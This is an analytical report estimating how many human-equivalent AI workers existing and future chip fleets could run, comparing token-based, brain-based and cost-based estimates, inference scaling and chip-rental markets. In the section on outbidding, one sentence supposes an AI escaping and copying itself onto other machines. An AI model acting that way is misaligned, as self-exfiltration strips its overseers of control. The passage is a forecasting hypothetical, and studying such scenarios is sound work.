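Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds also considers a human-level system that takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run. If a tenth of one year's computing power went to running copies for AI research, there would be about 3 trillion of them. Training the system would take more than 10 billion times the compute used to train GPT-4. The example is useful mainly for showing that the later human-level AI arrives, and the more compute the world has by then, the more copies can run at once.

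### Estimating the workforce from OpenAI's serving chips

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the formula to chips already serving customers. Epoch called the result speculative, but it is the most useful estimate for the deployment overhang because Epoch started from a real fleet and checked the answer against real use.

It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e at the time, with a plausible range of 0.8 million to 1.4 million, and that about 44% of them, or 480,000 H100e, were running models for customers. At their 8-bit peak, these chips would do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Utilisation between 5% and 30% gives a usable figure of around 10^25 FLOP a day, or about 12% of peak. Dividing by GPT-5's 100–600 billion FLOP per token gives roughly 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

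Usage data provides a separate estimate. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and volume was growing 5.8-fold a year, so by September it was probably about 4 billion. If each message averages 4,000 tokens and other companies' use of OpenAI's API adds another 25%, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion. Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month across its products that summer, or over 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

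The usage-based estimate is near the bottom of the hardware-based range. OpenAI's chips may have been able to produce more tokens than customers requested, perhaps at quiet times of day, or its models may have needed more compute to run than the middle of Epoch AI's range implies.

The next step is to decide how many tokens equal one human workday, which Epoch AI did in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, which it put at about 380 words a minute, or about 180,000 words (240,000 tokens) over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day are equivalent to about 80 million workers.

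The other starts from jobs that AI systems have done. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures how long its software tasks take human experts. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, and the same 19 trillion tokens correspond to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

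Epoch AI combined these prices into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It used both because the value of a token depends heavily on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through, but it uses far more than a person would to fix a program.

This table repeats the calculation with the other paces that forecasters have used. Every row uses the same fleet and 19 trillion tokens a day, but a different number of tokens per workday.

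| Price of a worker's time | Tokens per second | Tokens per 8-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner monologue of 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Average reading speed, 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 150,000 | 125 million |
| Thinking speed, 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 240,000 | 80 million |
| One token per tenth of a second of expert thought (Planned Obsolescence) | 10 | 290,000 | 66 million |
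| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, using few tokens (Epoch AI) | 28 | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, using many tokens (Epoch AI) | 280 | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Conversion rates based on reading and thinking speed give by far the largest workforces, but they have the least evidence behind them. They assume that a model's token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. The METR tasks suggest this wasn't true of GPT-5, at least in software. It used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would "think" while doing the same work, so its capability per token was about 0.03 to 0.3 of a person's. Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers falls within the range from the METR tasks and far below the 80 million from thinking speed.

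The METR price also has problems. The tasks come from software, where models are strong, and they are tidier than most office work. Someone who already knows a program well may fix it faster than METR's experts, who are new to it. If an experienced employee needs 20 minutes for a task that took the expert an hour, the model's tokens replace only a third as much of that employee's time, and the estimated workforce shrinks by the same factor.

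The table counts eight-hour workdays, so a copy that runs around the clock equals three workers. Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would become 900,000 workers on this basis. Published counts differ partly because some forecasters adjust for these longer hours and others do not.

Even at the METR price, with output tokens at $10 per million, the hour-long task costs between $1 and $10, while a software engineer might charge $50 to $100. OpenAI would therefore have a strong reason to use its own chips as workers on any task where the quality is good enough. But Epoch AI cautioned that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people in 2025, since no amount of computing power would have let GPT-5 do many of the things those people do.

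### The fleet at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's 7 million workers on 480,000 H100e come to about 15 workers for each H100e, or roughly five copies running day and night. OpenAI's 0.87 million serving H100e at the end of December were 1.8 times as many. If nothing else changed, those chips could supply:

7 million × 0.87 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 13 million workers

The 90% interval, scaled the same way, runs from about 700,000 to 540 million workers. At the same rate, all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would give about 25 million workers, and the world's 12–16 million running H100e 175–230 million.

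The assumption that nothing else changed could be wrong in either direction. By December, Nvidia's newer chips made up a larger part of OpenAI's fleet, and they run long agent sessions better than their H100e rating suggests, which would raise the number. Running the models at 4-bit precision, which the newer chips support, would also raise it, although Epoch AI had already allowed for this on the chips it thought OpenAI had in October. Models that "think" for longer before answering would lower the number because they use more tokens for each task, and OpenAI had good reason to use them to improve its answers.

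Thirteen million is still a very large number of workers for one company. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI developers together have around 10,000. But 13 million is small compared with the world's workforce of several billion. Their effect would depend on whether they were spread across the economy or concentrated on AI research.

### Using the human brain as the measure

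Before language models were good enough to price in tokens, forecasters often skipped tokens altogether. They estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a human brain and divided the available computing power by that:

workers = usable FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per brain

The method has the advantage of not assuming that human-level AI will be a language model, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. Karnofsky used 10^14 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to write. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, up to ten million times Karnofsky's figure.

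Epoch AI applied the brain method to its own October estimate. It divided 10^25 FLOP a day by 10^15 FLOP/s to get about 100,000 workers, which it mistakenly described as around 500 times fewer than the token method gave. The token method gave seven million, which is only about 60 times as many. Even that overstates the gap, because the brain calculation assumes 24-hour workdays and the token calculation assumes eight-hour ones. With eight-hour days in both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the token method gives about 20 times as many.

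The remaining gap arises because the token estimate implies that a worker needs very little compute. Seven million workers sharing 10^25 FLOP a day get about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP each, or only 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s over an eight-hour day. The next table applies each figure to OpenAI's 0.87 million serving H100e, with utilisation and the eight-hour day unchanged.

| Computing power per worker | Where the figure comes from | Workers |
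|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Implied by the token estimate (Epoch AI) | 13 million |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | Karnofsky's assumption (Cold Takes) | 6 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Carlsmith's estimate of what would suffice | 630,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Low estimate for the brain (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 6 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | High estimate for the brain (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | Fewer than 1 |

With the highest figure, all the chips that served ChatGPT's users at the end of 2025 could not run a single worker, so there would be no overhang. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would need between one ten-thousandth of the brain's figure and 10,000 times that figure. But even at 10^16 FLOP/s, the bottom of that range, OpenAI's chips could run only about 63,000 workers. They argued that a human-level system might need less than a brain because engineers face fewer constraints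 than evolution did, or more because early versions tend to be crude. Partly for this reason, they put the chance that such a system would run for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at 16%, assuming that someone had already invented it.

GPT-5's record on the METR tasks is hard to reconcile with estimates of the brain's computation as high as 10^20 FLOP/s. It did an hour of a programmer's work with between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a brain would use 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, at least 600,000 times as much. Even if the brain does that much computation, a model evidently doesn't need to copy it to fix a program.

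Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that programming was among the first things models learned to do well, while their forecast is about AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including work that takes people years to learn. That reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the token method. The estimate of 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day comes entirely from tasks that GPT-5 could already handle, and a model that can do the rest of a professional's job may use far more. If the first human-level model needs a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the estimate for OpenAI falls from 13 million workers to 130,000.

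## Correcting for the running cost of the first human-level model

The first human-level model may need far more computing power for a day's work than the count of 13 million workers allows, because developers can now get better answers from a model by spending more computing power on each task. Researchers call this inference scaling. OpenAI showed how well it works when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's chart suggests that about 100 times as much computing power per problem raised o1's score on a hard mathematics test from around 20% to around 80%. (OpenAI left the numbers off the axis for computing power, so the factor of 100 is an outsider's reading of the scale.)

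If a company first reaches human-level performance this way, it will have a model that can do a professional's work, but far fewer copies of it than the earlier counts suggest.

### Trading training compute for running compute

A developer can improve performance by training a larger model or by running its existing model for longer on each task. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines how far one can replace the other.

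The simplest technique is to ask the model for many answers and keep the best. With AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, using about 30 times as much compute to run the model could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Another technique is search, in which a game-playing program looks further ahead before each move. For weaker programs playing the board game Hex, about 40 times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training. Strong programs needed much less extra search to do the same, but as play became perfect, search could no longer replace training.

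The rates depend on the kind of task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected roughly these, starting from models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Extra running compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into smaller tasks | 100–1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where many attempts are cheap to make and to check | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 1,000–10,000 times |

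The last row covers tasks such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. The researchers had seen such large savings in training compute only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, and they expected few economically important tasks to be similar. The middle row matters more for professional work. GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ by about a hundredfold in training compute, so on some tasks a company could get roughly the performance of its next model from its current one by paying 100 to 1,000 times as much per answer.

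A developer can also use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that training a smaller model on more text cuts running costs about fivefold but takes about 16 times as much training compute. The developer can also remove 90% of a model's weights and retrain the rest over several rounds, for about 4.5 times the original training compute. A company with many customers has a strong reason to use these methods, because it pays the running cost on every request. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to sell models that are cheap to run and to use more capable, expensive versions only on a small scale, perhaps for their own AI research.

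Suppose a company reaches human-level performance with a tenth of the training compute by using 30 times as much compute on each task. The ratio of training compute to running compute, which Karnofsky and Davidson used to count copies, falls 300-fold. On a fleet of fixed size, the number of copies falls only 30-fold. But the company gets its human-level model sooner than it would by training a larger one, when its fleet is smaller, so the number of copies falls further.

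### Greenblatt's 20,000 workers

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used inference scaling to challenge the earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions of workers. His calculation in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* starts from money instead of tokens.

1. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. Greenblatt expected this to triple every year. After three years it would be 27 times as high, or about $15 million an hour.
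2. He priced a top human expert at $300 an hour. At that price, $15 million buys 50,000 hours of expert work.
3. He supposed that the first AI as capable as a top expert would cost ten times as much as the person. The same money then runs only 5,000 copies.
4. A copy can work around the clock, which gives it about four times as many working hours as a person. The 5,000 copies do the work of 20,000 people.

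Greenblatt called this a low-effort estimate. The tenfold cost in step 3 is an assumption, and the number of workers is inversely proportional to it. The company could run 200,000 workers if the AI cost the same as a person, or 2 million if it cost a tenth as much. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI uses all its compute to run copies, leaving none for research.

The spending forecast has held up well so far. Tripling $5 billion twice gives $45 billion for 2026, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected.

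Greenblatt didn't expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini, which he judged roughly as capable as GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper to run, and OpenAI trained it about a year and a half after GPT-4. That is an improvement of about 20 times a year. He admitted picking a striking example, but he thought AI systems would speed up AI research enough to more than make up for it. If the improvement were 50 times a year, the spending that ran 20,000 workers would run a million a year later, and triple the spending would run three million.

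In the discussion under the post, Greenblatt said it was plausible that the shortage would last three months or less. His own figure of 50 times a year gives an improvement of only about 2.7 times in three months, which would raise 20,000 workers to about 53,000, too few to end the shortage. For it to end that quickly, the new models would have to speed up research much more than he assumed.

The reader also suggested that a three-month shortage would make little strategic difference. Greenblatt disagreed, because once costs had fallen, the money that used to buy an expert-level AI could buy a substantially superhuman one. A company would then have plenty of expert-level AIs and a few systems better than any expert. The post also suggests that a company might hardly use its first expert-level AI if it could get more done by spending less on each of a larger number of tasks.

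### Why an expensive first model has less impact

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, started from Amodei's estimate that a training cluster could run millions of copies of the finished model. If developers reach a given level of performance by using 100 times as much inference instead of training a larger model, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and the deployment overhang shrinks by the same factor. A company could instead keep more copies running at a slower speed. Amodei expected copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and Ord pointed out that a hundredfold increase in inference could make them slower than people.

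The cost per copy also affects how fast a company can expand. If a human-level model costs much less to run than a person's wages, its owner can make large profits, buy more chips and run more copies. If it costs more, the owner has no such profits to reinvest. Ord thought there might be a period in which human-level AI existed but cost more than human labour. Governments could then see demonstrations of it, and safety researchers could study it, before it had much effect on the wider economy.

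This argument assumes that developers spend the extra compute when customers use the model, but they can also spend it during training. For example, a developer can have a model work on a problem at great length, then train the next model to reach the same answer directly. The long reasoning is then needed only once, and the new model can work at length from a better starting point. According to Ord, OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data generated by running o1 many times. Repeating this process could bring human-level AI sooner, and Ord considered its effects much harder to predict. It also makes a shortage of copies less likely to last.

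### Longer tasks or more spending on each task

Models now use far more tokens per request than they did in 2023, but this is weaker evidence for Ord's side than it looks, because some of the increase comes from models taking on bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for dividing the cost of each task by what a person would charge to do it.

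Suppose one model can do a one-hour task for $10, and an engineer charges $100 for the same work. Its successor can do an eight-hour task for $80, when the engineer would charge $800. The successor costs eight times as much per task but still a tenth of what the engineer charges, so a fleet can run the same number of human-equivalent workers. If the successor instead needed $1,600 for the eight-hour task, it would cost twice as much as the engineer, and the fleet could run only a twentieth as many workers. Redwood Research counts only the second kind of increase as inference scaling, because a developer can't repeat it for long before the AI costs too much to be useful.

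Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from models that could do longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost. It thought some advances, such as the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on spending much more compute relative to human cost. But its post offers no measurements, and the graphs use made-up data.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord uses a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results to estimate what each model costs per hour of work that a software engineer would charge $120 for. The chart plots the cost of running a model against its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time.

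At the task length where each model was cheapest, costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Near the limits of their ability, models often cost 10 to 100 times as much per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour near its limit, and o3 cost $350 at the end of its range. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but about $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as the engineer. A model working at its time horizon also fails half the time, so the cost per completed task is at least twice the cost per attempt.

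Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending. The correlation was weak and based on a handful of models. He warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may only be estimates, and that the true costs could be several times lower. Grok 4 fits Redwood Research's account better. It came out about a year after Claude Sonnet 3.5 and was much stronger, yet its best hourly cost was the same.

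The evidence on how costs changed during 2025 is mixed. The cost of running a model near the limit of its abilities is clearer, and it matters more for the first human-level model. That model is by definition the first that can do nearly all of a professional's work, so it will probably be near its limit on the hardest parts of the job and well within it on the rest. If a tenth of the work costs 100 times as much as usual and the rest costs the usual amount, the whole job costs about 11 times as much.

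### How quickly the price of a given ability falls

Developers can make an expensive model's capabilities cheaper by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, generating each token with less computation, and buying better chips. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

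Broader studies give similar or faster rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the price had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises their study.

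These rates probably overstate how quickly the price of a whole professional job would fall. Small models that imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and to be less reliable elsewhere. Epoch AI also expects that below some size, a model can't be a capable general agent, however well its developers train it. However, all of these studies measured progress made mostly by people, and human-level models might speed it up.

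Gundlach and colleagues also note that much recent progress on benchmarks has come from more expensive models, so the price of a given score can fall quickly while the best available model stays expensive. Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power to widen the gap in 2026 by making the top models more expensive while most users moved to smaller ones.

Models slightly weaker than the best are already much cheaper to run. In October 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running a frontier model at once, or billions running efficient open models (ones that anyone can download). A company could therefore run at least ten times as many agents by using a weaker model. That model may be only modestly less capable, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models had trailed the best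 closed ones by about four months since January, though the most efficient open models may be further behind.

### The running example with higher costs

The table below applies higher running costs to the 0.87 million H100e that OpenAI used for serving at the end of 2025. The last column assumes an H100e costs $2 an hour, close to the price Epoch AI used for Anthropic.

| Computing power needed by the first human-level model | Workers | Chip cost per hour of human work |
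|---|---|---|
| The same per workday as GPT-5 | 13 million | $0.40 |
| 10 times as much | 1.3 million | $4 |
| 100 times as much | 130,000 | $40 |
| Enough to cost ten times as much as a $300-an-hour expert (Greenblatt) | 1,700 | $3,000 |

The $0.40 in the first row is low but not absurd. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed roughly estimated from METR's work that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert labour on tasks that models could already solve. That comes to about $1 per hour of labour, or 5 million workers on OpenAI's serving chips.

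Greenblatt's assumption is much more severe than a hundredfold increase in running cost. An AI worker that needs 100 times as much computing power as GPT-5 still costs only $40 an hour in chips. The cost would have to rise about 750-fold from GPT-5's level to match a $300-an-hour expert, and 7,500-fold to reach Greenblatt's tenfold premium. Ord's hourly costs look higher than those in the table partly because he used the prices that developers charge customers, which are well above the cost of the chips. A developer using its own fleet doesn't pay that markup, but it gives up the revenue it could have earned from customers.

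A tenfold to hundredfold increase in running cost therefore seems the more useful range to assume. It matches the extra cost that Ord found when models work near their limits. Li's estimate of the number of frontier agents implies an increase near the bottom of that range. If about 100 million H100e exist by the end of 2027, as current growth rates suggest, his figures come to between 0.3 and 1.7 agents per H100e. The running example has about five copies per H100e, or 3 to 15 times as many. The comparison is loose, because an agent in his estimate may do more or less work than one of those copies.

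Each row of the table describes the day the model is finished. This is how long it would take for the cost to fall back to GPT-5's level, if OpenAI kept the same number of chips:

| Annual fall in cost | After a tenfold increase | After a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 13 times (Emberson and Roodman) | 11 months | 22 months |
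| 50 times (Greenblatt) | 7 months | 14 months |

OpenAI's fleet would also be growing, by about fourfold in 2026 according to Epoch AI's forecast. Part of the 13-fold annual fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which Greenblatt put at about 1.5 times a year, so the computing power needed per task falls closer to ninefold. Together with a fourfold larger fleet, that would multiply the number of workers by about 35 in a year. The 130,000 workers in the hundredfold case would become about 4.5 million, and would pass 13 million after about 15 months. Starting from the 1,700 workers in Greenblatt's case, reaching 13 million would take about two and a half years.

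OpenAI could also reserve the hundredfold compute for the hardest tenth of each job and run the model with much less on the rest. Its serving chips could then supply about 1.2 million AI workers on the first day.

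## Estimating how much of the fleet could switch, and how fast

In every count so far, we have assumed that OpenAI could switch all its serving chips to the new model on the day it was ready. Those chips are already in use, and how many a company could spare depends on what it wants the copies for. It could offer the new model to its existing customers in place of the old one, take chips away from customers for its own research, or take over chips that other companies are using.

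### What limits each kind of switch

Replacing the model that customers use is mostly a software change. The operator loads the new weights onto the same chips, and the company keeps its revenue. The main physical limit is memory, because the weights have to fit on the chips. Epoch AI based its estimate of the world's inference capacity on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4-bit precision. That is less than 4% of the memory in a rack of 72 GB200 chips. An H100 has only 80 GB, so the same weights fill most of a standard eight-chip server and leave about 140 GB for users' KV caches. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.5 GB of cache, so the server has room for about 30 such agents and the rack for nearly 3,000. Per chip, the GB200 can hold about ten times as many agents as the H100, although its H100e rating is only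 2.5 times as high.

A human-level model might be much larger than Kimi K2.6. With ten trillion weights, it would still fit in one GB200 rack but would need eight H100 servers, and data moves much more slowly between servers than inside one. OpenAI could avoid some of this problem by leaving smaller models on its old chips to answer simple requests and keeping its newer chips for the new model.

After this kind of switch, customers still decide what to ask, and many of them will keep asking for recipes and help with emails. The new model does a professional's work only when someone gives it that work, so the switch doesn't give the company a workforce of its own.

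Moving chips from customers to internal research gives the company a workforce of model copies that can start before the model is released, but the company loses the revenue from those customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, for example, spent around $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, while its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year, or about $3 billion a year at the first quarter's rate. Each dollar spent on computing for customers therefore supported roughly three dollars of revenue at the start of the quarter and nine by the end. At those rates, a company would rent extra chips or cut back free use long before it turned paying customers away.

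A company could also use its chips when customer demand is low. Before its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at busy times of day and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests that some of its chips had spare capacity at night.

A company can take over other companies' chips only if the owners agree, and many owners have already promised theirs to someone else for years. A new data centre takes most of a year to build and then two or three months to fill with hardware, so for the first few months a company can only bid for chips that are already running. For security, a developer (or a government that has taken an interest) may also refuse to put a model's weights on servers it doesn't control, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

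### How busy the chips are

Epoch AI's estimates of supply and demand suggest that the world has plenty of chips for chatbots but may not have enough for agents. The GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens a second they could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6:

| Kind of request | Context | Output tokens per second |
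|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| Agent in a long session | 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The newsletter Exponential View counted about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers, including both the text models read and the text they wrote. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they were writing fewer than 600 million a second, about 3% of what these chips could produce with short requests.

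Demand from agents could be far higher. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as staff at Meta, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The top of that range is eight times what the chips could supply in long sessions. A human-level model doing a professional's job would presumably work in long sessions too, so its copies would compete for the scarcest kind of capacity. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model, and outsiders don't know how large the leading closed models are.

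Rental prices also point to a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Anthropic's chief executive said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, which led to "difficulties with compute".

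Prices kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January the rental price had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had at the start of the year, though chips normally lose value as better ones appear. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took these figures from Ornn, a start-up that arranges short-term chip rentals. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* notes that the firm's cryptocurrency arm had led an investment in Ornn, so neither is neutral. But other sellers were raising prices too. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its rates by 17–21% from 1 October.

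The rental market weakened in November, at least for some chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in its ordinary commercial sense. The price of a B300 had reached $7.72 an hour at the end of October and soon fell 7%, but it was still almost 60% higher than a year earlier. SpaceX cut its price for short rentals of small groups of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the cut, quotes analysts at New Street Research, who saw no collapse and thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

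Elon Musk gave another explanation for the fall in GPU rental prices. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters cost more. He is selling both, so he has reason to play down the fall. But the difference makes sense, because training a large model needs many thousands of chips with fast links between them, while running one needs fast links only among the chips that share a set of weights. If he is right, a company looking for places to run copies of a model could use the small clusters that are hard to sell for training.

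### How quickly chips have changed hands

The best example of a fast transfer is the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic expected to have access within the month. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding agent for most paying subscribers and stopped reducing some of those limits at peak times.

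Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX is unusually easy to leave. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from SpaceX's share prospectus, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Either party may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title, but neither company is firmly committed for more than about three months at a time. A company with a human-level model could offer SpaceX more money and have the whole site about three months later.

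However, some of Colossus 1's capacity was spare. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was moving its own training to the newer Colossus 2, and that the prospectus calls the deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". So the deal shows that a company can hand over 300,000 H100e in a month or two when it has somewhere else to do its own work. It is much weaker evidence of how fast an owner would give up chips it was using.

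According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a Chinese report from late November, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, two and a half times the original price, as SpaceX delivered more capacity. Google was paying SpaceX another $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029. Anthropic's executives had told analysts that their lease wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Musk disputed this, but SpaceX was reportedly already offering other customers about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic might give up.

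Chips in Asia came onto the market even faster. Within weeks of the American government announcing new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad, data centres that had expected to rent to those companies began looking for American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The chips didn't have to move because customers can use them from another continent.

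Switching would be easier still if buyers could trade computing power like oil or metals. Start-ups and exchanges are trying to set up futures markets for it. When Newcomer wrote about them, regulators had asked for comments on the contracts but hadn't approved any of the markets. Newcomer thought the biggest open question was whether an hour on one chip is close enough to an hour on another.

### Could a company with human-level AI outbid everyone?

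Some forecasters argue that the world's whole stock of chips is the right fleet to count, because competition would soon shift nearly all of it to human-level AI. Suppose Company A has an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and Company C rents out chips. Company A can earn much more revenue from an hour on those chips than C's other customers can, so it outbids them and spends the profits on renting more chips, until its AI is running on nearly all the world's chips. If Company B has an equally good AI, the two bid against each other, and Company C's chips run human-level AI whoever wins. Much the same would happen if someone stole the weights and published them, if the AI escaped and copied itself onto other machines, or if rivals caught up a few months later. A war that stopped chip production wouldn't prevent this, since it requires only the existing model and chips.

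Other forecasters accept that the company would get more chips over time but doubt that it would get them quickly. Company A first has to find customers, who need time to decide what to spend on a new kind of worker, however cheap it is. Company C has already promised much of its capacity under long contracts. Rival AI developers are also bidding, and a government might restrict the model to secure sites. On this view, Company A at first gets only a small part of the world's chips, though that could still multiply the number of copies many times. These forecasters would start from the chips that one developer already has and multiply by the number of developers at the same level, perhaps two or three.

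The case for counting the world's chips depends heavily on how much computing power the first human-level model needs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which works out to at most about $5.70 per H100e-hour. In the running example, a model that needs as much computing power as GPT-5 does five hours of human work per H100e-hour. A model that needs ten times as much does half an hour of work, so the chips cost about $11 per hour of work. If it needs a hundred times as much, they cost about $115. A software engineer might charge $50 to $100 an hour. At $11, Company A could pay several times the going rate for chips and still make money. At $115, it would lose money on most jobs even at the going rate, so the bidding war would never start.

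The argument also depends on there being enough buyers. Half of the world's running chips at the end of 2025 would be 6 to 8 million H100e, or 20 to 27 times the size of Colossus 1. At Anthropic's price, they would cost $300–400 billion a year. With a tenfold running cost, they could do the work of 9 to 12 million people. Company A would have to sell all that work or persuade investors that it soon could.

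The slower view depends on contracts and customers holding out for long enough to matter. They probably would for a few weeks, but they are less likely to for a year, because contracts like Anthropic's end on 90 days' notice and investors have already lent and spent enormous sums on much weaker AI. One forecaster who favours counting the world's chips accepts that the company may have only its own fleet for a while, but doubts that anything in that period would change the long-run result. The period still matters a great deal for takeoff speed if the company uses it to improve its AI.

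### How long a new model takes to reach the fleet

Developers can load a new model onto their chips quickly, but in 2026 they spent weeks deciding whether it was safe to do so. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and business customers would get access over the coming days. OpenAI therefore had the model for at least 27 days before anyone outside the company could use it through the release. Google also initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

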